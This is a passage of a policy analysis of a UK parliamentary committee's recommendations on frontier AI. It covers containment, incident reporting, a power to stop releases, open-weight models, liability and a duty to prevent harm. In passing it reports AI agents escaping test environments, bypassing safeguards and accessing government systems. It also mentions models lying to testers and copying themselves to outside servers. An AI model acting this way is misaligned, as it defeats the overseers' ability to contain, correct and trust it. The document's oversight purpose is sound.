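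But ministers would have to choose while experts disagree. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing published the day before the hearing, Rough (2026) notes continuing disputes over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Ministers could begin with a few provisional limits on capabilities and revise them each year.

### Access to models and checks on companies' claims

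The committee wants statutory powers of access to models and independent verification of developers' safety claims. It argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that a company discloses an incident, or that anyone acts when AISI and the company disagree. AISI's loss of access in September 2026 had already shown that access before release was not guaranteed.

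The third is easier to overlook. Suppose AISI gets all the access it wants to Larkspur's model, finds that the safeguards fail against a determined attacker, and advises a delay, but Larkspur's own team considers the risk small. At present, Larkspur can release the model the next morning.

In February, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the existing arrangement, which combines AISI's work with developers before release with enforcement by regulators afterwards. He called it "an appropriate starting position", according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). His argument was reasonable while companies kept sharing their models, but it did not address what would happen if they stopped.

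### Before release: internal use and evidence of safety

Developers would also face controls on training, internal deployment and model containment, and would have to provide evidence of safety before release. The committee wants containment to be enforceable. It points out that agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

This part of the report goes further than EU law clearly does, since lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model still in the laboratory. If a UK law applied to Larkspur's development work, the company would need secure test environments even for a model it never meant to sell. Such a law would be hard to apply because the work happens in Toronto. Britain could make secure testing a condition of selling any Larkspur model in London, but it would need Canadian inspectors or Larkspur's own records to check that the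 company had complied.

In its summary, the committee calls the missing material "safety-proof evidence". Requiring literal proof would block every frontier release, because AISI has told the prime minister that nobody can yet reliably prove that safety methods will work on more powerful systems. A workable law would require a reasoned case that the remaining risk is acceptable, much like the EU's model report. The UK could improve on the EU's timing by requiring that case several weeks before release.

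### Incident reports and the power to stop

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends mandatory incident reporting, and its earlier questions suggest it had a broad range of events in mind. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), it asked whether firms would accept a duty to report deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and signs that human control may be failing. These events can occur without injuring anyone, whereas the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm to have already occurred.

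A duty that covered every item on that list might produce too many reports. Models often mislead their testers, sometimes in exercises designed to see whether they will. If Larkspur ran 5,000 such exercises and its model lied in 200 of them, a regulator would learn more from one summary than from 200 notices. But an agent that copied itself to an outside server would deserve its own report within days.

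Parliament had also heard that officials have little power to halt a release. At the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which UK regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks in its design. Narayan's only example was a set of legal conditions on automated decision-making. Narayan said that in most other areas, regulators check compliance after release.

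The Commons committee calls for a "power to stop" that would fill this gap. The power would be most useful before launch, when few people depend on the model. Once hospitals and banks use Larkspur's model, suddenly halting it could cause harm, so the law should also allow milder orders, such as disabling one dangerous function or limiting access to vetted customers.

### Models that nobody can recall

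The committee makes a separate recommendation on open-weight releases because developers cannot undo them. It is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. It expects that British businesses could come to depend widely on these models.

Ministers had spoken more warmly about openness. In July, Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that open-source software had let a child in a constituency like Narayan's learn programming on a cheap computer, and hoped to repeat this with AI. Openness conflicts less with stronger safeguards than it seems to, because a small model that runs on a school computer offers most of that benefit, and the safeguards could apply only to the few models whose misuse would be catastrophic.

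A law could require developers to release those models in stages. Larkspur would first offer its model as an online service, then have testers retrain a copy to see how quickly they could strip out the safeguards, and publish the weights only if the stripped model stayed below the risk threshold. The law would not stop a company in China that sells nothing in Britain from skipping these steps. A UK regulator could only tell British hospitals or power companies not to use that company's model.

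### Liability and staff who speak up

The remaining recommendations concern people who are harmed and people who report danger. On liability, the Commons committee was following criticism by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which concluded in September that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often smaller and less able to find faults.

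Suppose a hospital in Leeds buys Larkspur's model under a contract that makes the hospital responsible for every error. The model then misreads a known type of scan, and patients suffer. Larkspur could have found the fault in a week of testing, but the hospital had neither the access nor the staff to find the fault itself. A rule that limited such contract terms would give Larkspur a reason to run the tests. It should still leave the hospital liable for its own mistakes, such as using the model for a task that Larkspur had warned against.

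The testimony from Kokotajlo and Adler gives limited support for better whistleblower protection. Both described pressure over what staff said publicly about the technology, but the law most urgently needs to protect employees who privately tell a regulator about a specific danger. Former employees also speak more freely than current ones, so Parliament knows less about present conditions inside the companies than about past ones.

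### A duty to prevent harm

The committee lists five approaches to regulation and says that none is sufficient by itself:

- targeted laws and rules against known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with protections and remedies for individuals
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety

Ministers already use some of these. In February, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had sought powers to bring more chatbots under online safety law and was clarifying developers' criminal liability for models that can produce child sexual abuse material. The duty to prevent harm is more ambitious than these two measures, which deal with harms that legislators can name in advance, because it could cover harms that nobody has identified yet.

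EU law and its Code of Practice mostly set out procedures for developers to follow. A duty to prevent harm would instead require Larkspur to achieve that result, by whatever means it chose.

Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, Larkspur submits its EU model report a month after the Code's deadline, but its testing was excellent and the model harms nobody. A British court would probably find that it had met a duty to prevent harm. In the second, Larkspur follows every step in the Code, but its engineers notice a new way for agents to escape and do nothing because no procedure mentions it. The EU could still argue that Larkspur failed to reduce a systemic risk, though the company would point to its complete paperwork. Under a British duty, that paperwork would not be a sufficient defence if Larkspur knew of the danger and could have dealt with it.

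Britain has long experience with this kind of law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Prosecutors need to show only that an employer exposed people to a risk, not that anyone was hurt. The employer must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Inspectors publish guidance on common dangers, and companies that follow it usually comply with the Act.

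A duty for AI developers would need similar limits. No company can prevent every harm from a general-purpose model, because criminals and honest people can both use one to write a convincing letter. Parliament would have to decide whether developers are responsible only for misuse they could have foreseen, and whether Larkspur breaches the duty when it creates a danger or only after someone is harmed. Treating the creation of a danger as a breach is much better for catastrophic risks, because a penalty after an epidemic comes too late to prevent it.

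The main objection is that developers would be unsure what is reasonable. A factory owner can find out because courts have decided thousands of cases about unsafe machinery. Larkspur would have no such cases to consult, and it might respond by withholding a useful model from Britain or by hiring lawyers instead of the engineers it needs. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by recognising the EU's Code as good evidence of reasonable practice, while making clear that a developer must also act on dangers the Code leaves out.

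### A regulator separate from AISI

The committee praises AISI's expertise but says that AISI "is not a regulator". It says that the voluntary cooperation and access to talent on which the institute relies must be "protected and strengthened". This reasoning favours giving the new powers to a separate body, since companies would probably share less with an enforcer and some researchers might not want to work for one.

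ControlAI has instead proposed making AISI itself an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. This would be quicker to set up and would avoid building a second team of specialists, who are scarce. The people who found a fault could also order its repair. But a regulator that also runs dangerous tests, like those that went wrong at AISI in July 2026, would have to supervise itself. A separate body could set safety rules for AISI's laboratories too, which is a good reason to accept a second team and a slower setup.

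### Tracing the advice

Footnotes link a few of the committee's claims to particular witnesses. The report says Britain could export AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems are safe and reliable, and cites evidence that the computer scientists Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall gave to the Business and Trade Committee in April. The report also warns that frontier AI is advancing faster than the UK's ability to manage the risks, citing several early questions from an oral hearing. Judging by the question numbers, this was probably the researchers' panel on 13 October.

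The committee's main recommendations resemble earlier think tank proposals, but it is harder to show that those proposals influenced the committee. The Ada Lovelace Institute has sought similar statutory access since 2024. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed incident reporting, also in 2024, but its first steps applied to public bodies, and the committee wants mandatory reports. The recommendation to separate the regulator from AISI matches GovAI's 2025 proposal. None of these three organisations had a witness at the October hearing.

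The idea of a duty to prevent harm also has precedents. *An Ethical AI Future*, by Policy Connect, a think tank that works with parliamentarians, called for statutory duties to achieve "doing no harm" and for an international convention on AI ethics. The wording is close to two of the committee's five approaches. But the paper's duties would work through the governance and culture of organisations in general, while the committee's would apply to AI developers. British legislators could also have taken the idea from health and safety law rather than from a think tank.

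The summer's incidents had already shown MPs that containment and reporting were weak. Think tanks' earlier work may have mattered more for giving MPs workable proposals than for pointing out these weaknesses. The committee could help outsiders judge this by publishing, with each recommendation, the submissions that had proposed something similar.

### The response from ministers and critics

Ministers talked mainly about growth and independence from foreign suppliers at the start of their July evidence. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain should secure enough foreign chips, buy them from more suppliers and develop its own strengths in selected fields. By September the discussion had shifted because of the agents' escapes. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that, according to AISI's tests, the length of hacking tasks models could reliably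 complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

The government still avoided committing to legislation. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to Byrne, senior officials admitted at the October hearing that the government had not decided how or when to act.

Twelve days after the report appeared, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs about four principles for AI. Byrne said they echoed many of the committee's own. The table compares the two sets.

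| Burnham's principle | Related recommendations |
|---|---|
| People stay in control and can intervene | Containment, controls on internal use, the power to stop |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting |
| Independent experts check developers, perhaps from inside the companies | Access to models, verification of safety claims |
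| AI serves good ends, and developers keep models from bad actors | Safeguards for irreversible release |

The principles are not binding, do not specify who decides how much risk is acceptable, and do not cover liability or whistleblowers. A week later, Reynolds rejected a legal requirement for independent testing before release, so the government may want independent checks only where companies agree to them. Select committees normally expect a reply within two months, which would make the formal response due in mid-January 2027.

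As new evidence of urgency, Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November alone than in the previous six months combined. AISI's letter to him was more cautious than the committee, which had stated as fact that AI was outpacing Britain's ability to manage its risks. AISI said that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" and called this highly uncertain.

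The companies are divided over regulation. Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" over which rules were needed, and Burnham said that people in leading laboratories had told him intervention was necessary. This division makes it somewhat easier for ministers to act, but a company that supports regulation in general may still oppose a specific rule that would delay its next model.

In evidence from February, Narayan made the more basic objection that AI is a general-purpose method, so legislators would do better to identify specific harms and let existing regulators deal with them. But no sector regulator is responsible for an AI agent that escapes during a developer's test.

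Others think the committee asked for too little. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers had urged Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The committee's five approaches do not include a ban. The power to stop could achieve part of the same aim, but only if a regulator learned about a dangerous model early enough to use that power.

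### A convention in 2027

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that most leading developers are in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Alongside its report, it published a call for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when the UK chairs the G20. The call gives think tanks a clearer chance to contribute than they had before the committee made its domestic recommendations. The US and China both belong to the G20, so an agreement there could reach developers that a British law cannot, including those that publish their models' weights.

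This could be slow, judging by Britain's record with an earlier treaty. The UK signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in 2024, but no signatory had ratified it when the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked about it in February 2026. Narayan saw no significant obstacles but said the work required was extensive. That treaty largely builds on its signatories' existing human rights law. A convention that limited how American and Chinese companies train their models would require far more of governments, and countries would need a way to check that others were complying.

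G20 members might be able to reach a smaller agreement sooner, in which they promise to warn each other of serious incidents and recognise each other's tests, and leave limits on training for later. But developers do not have to report incidents to the British government, so Britain would need to pass at least the incident-reporting part of the committee's domestic programme into law before it could keep its side of the agreement.
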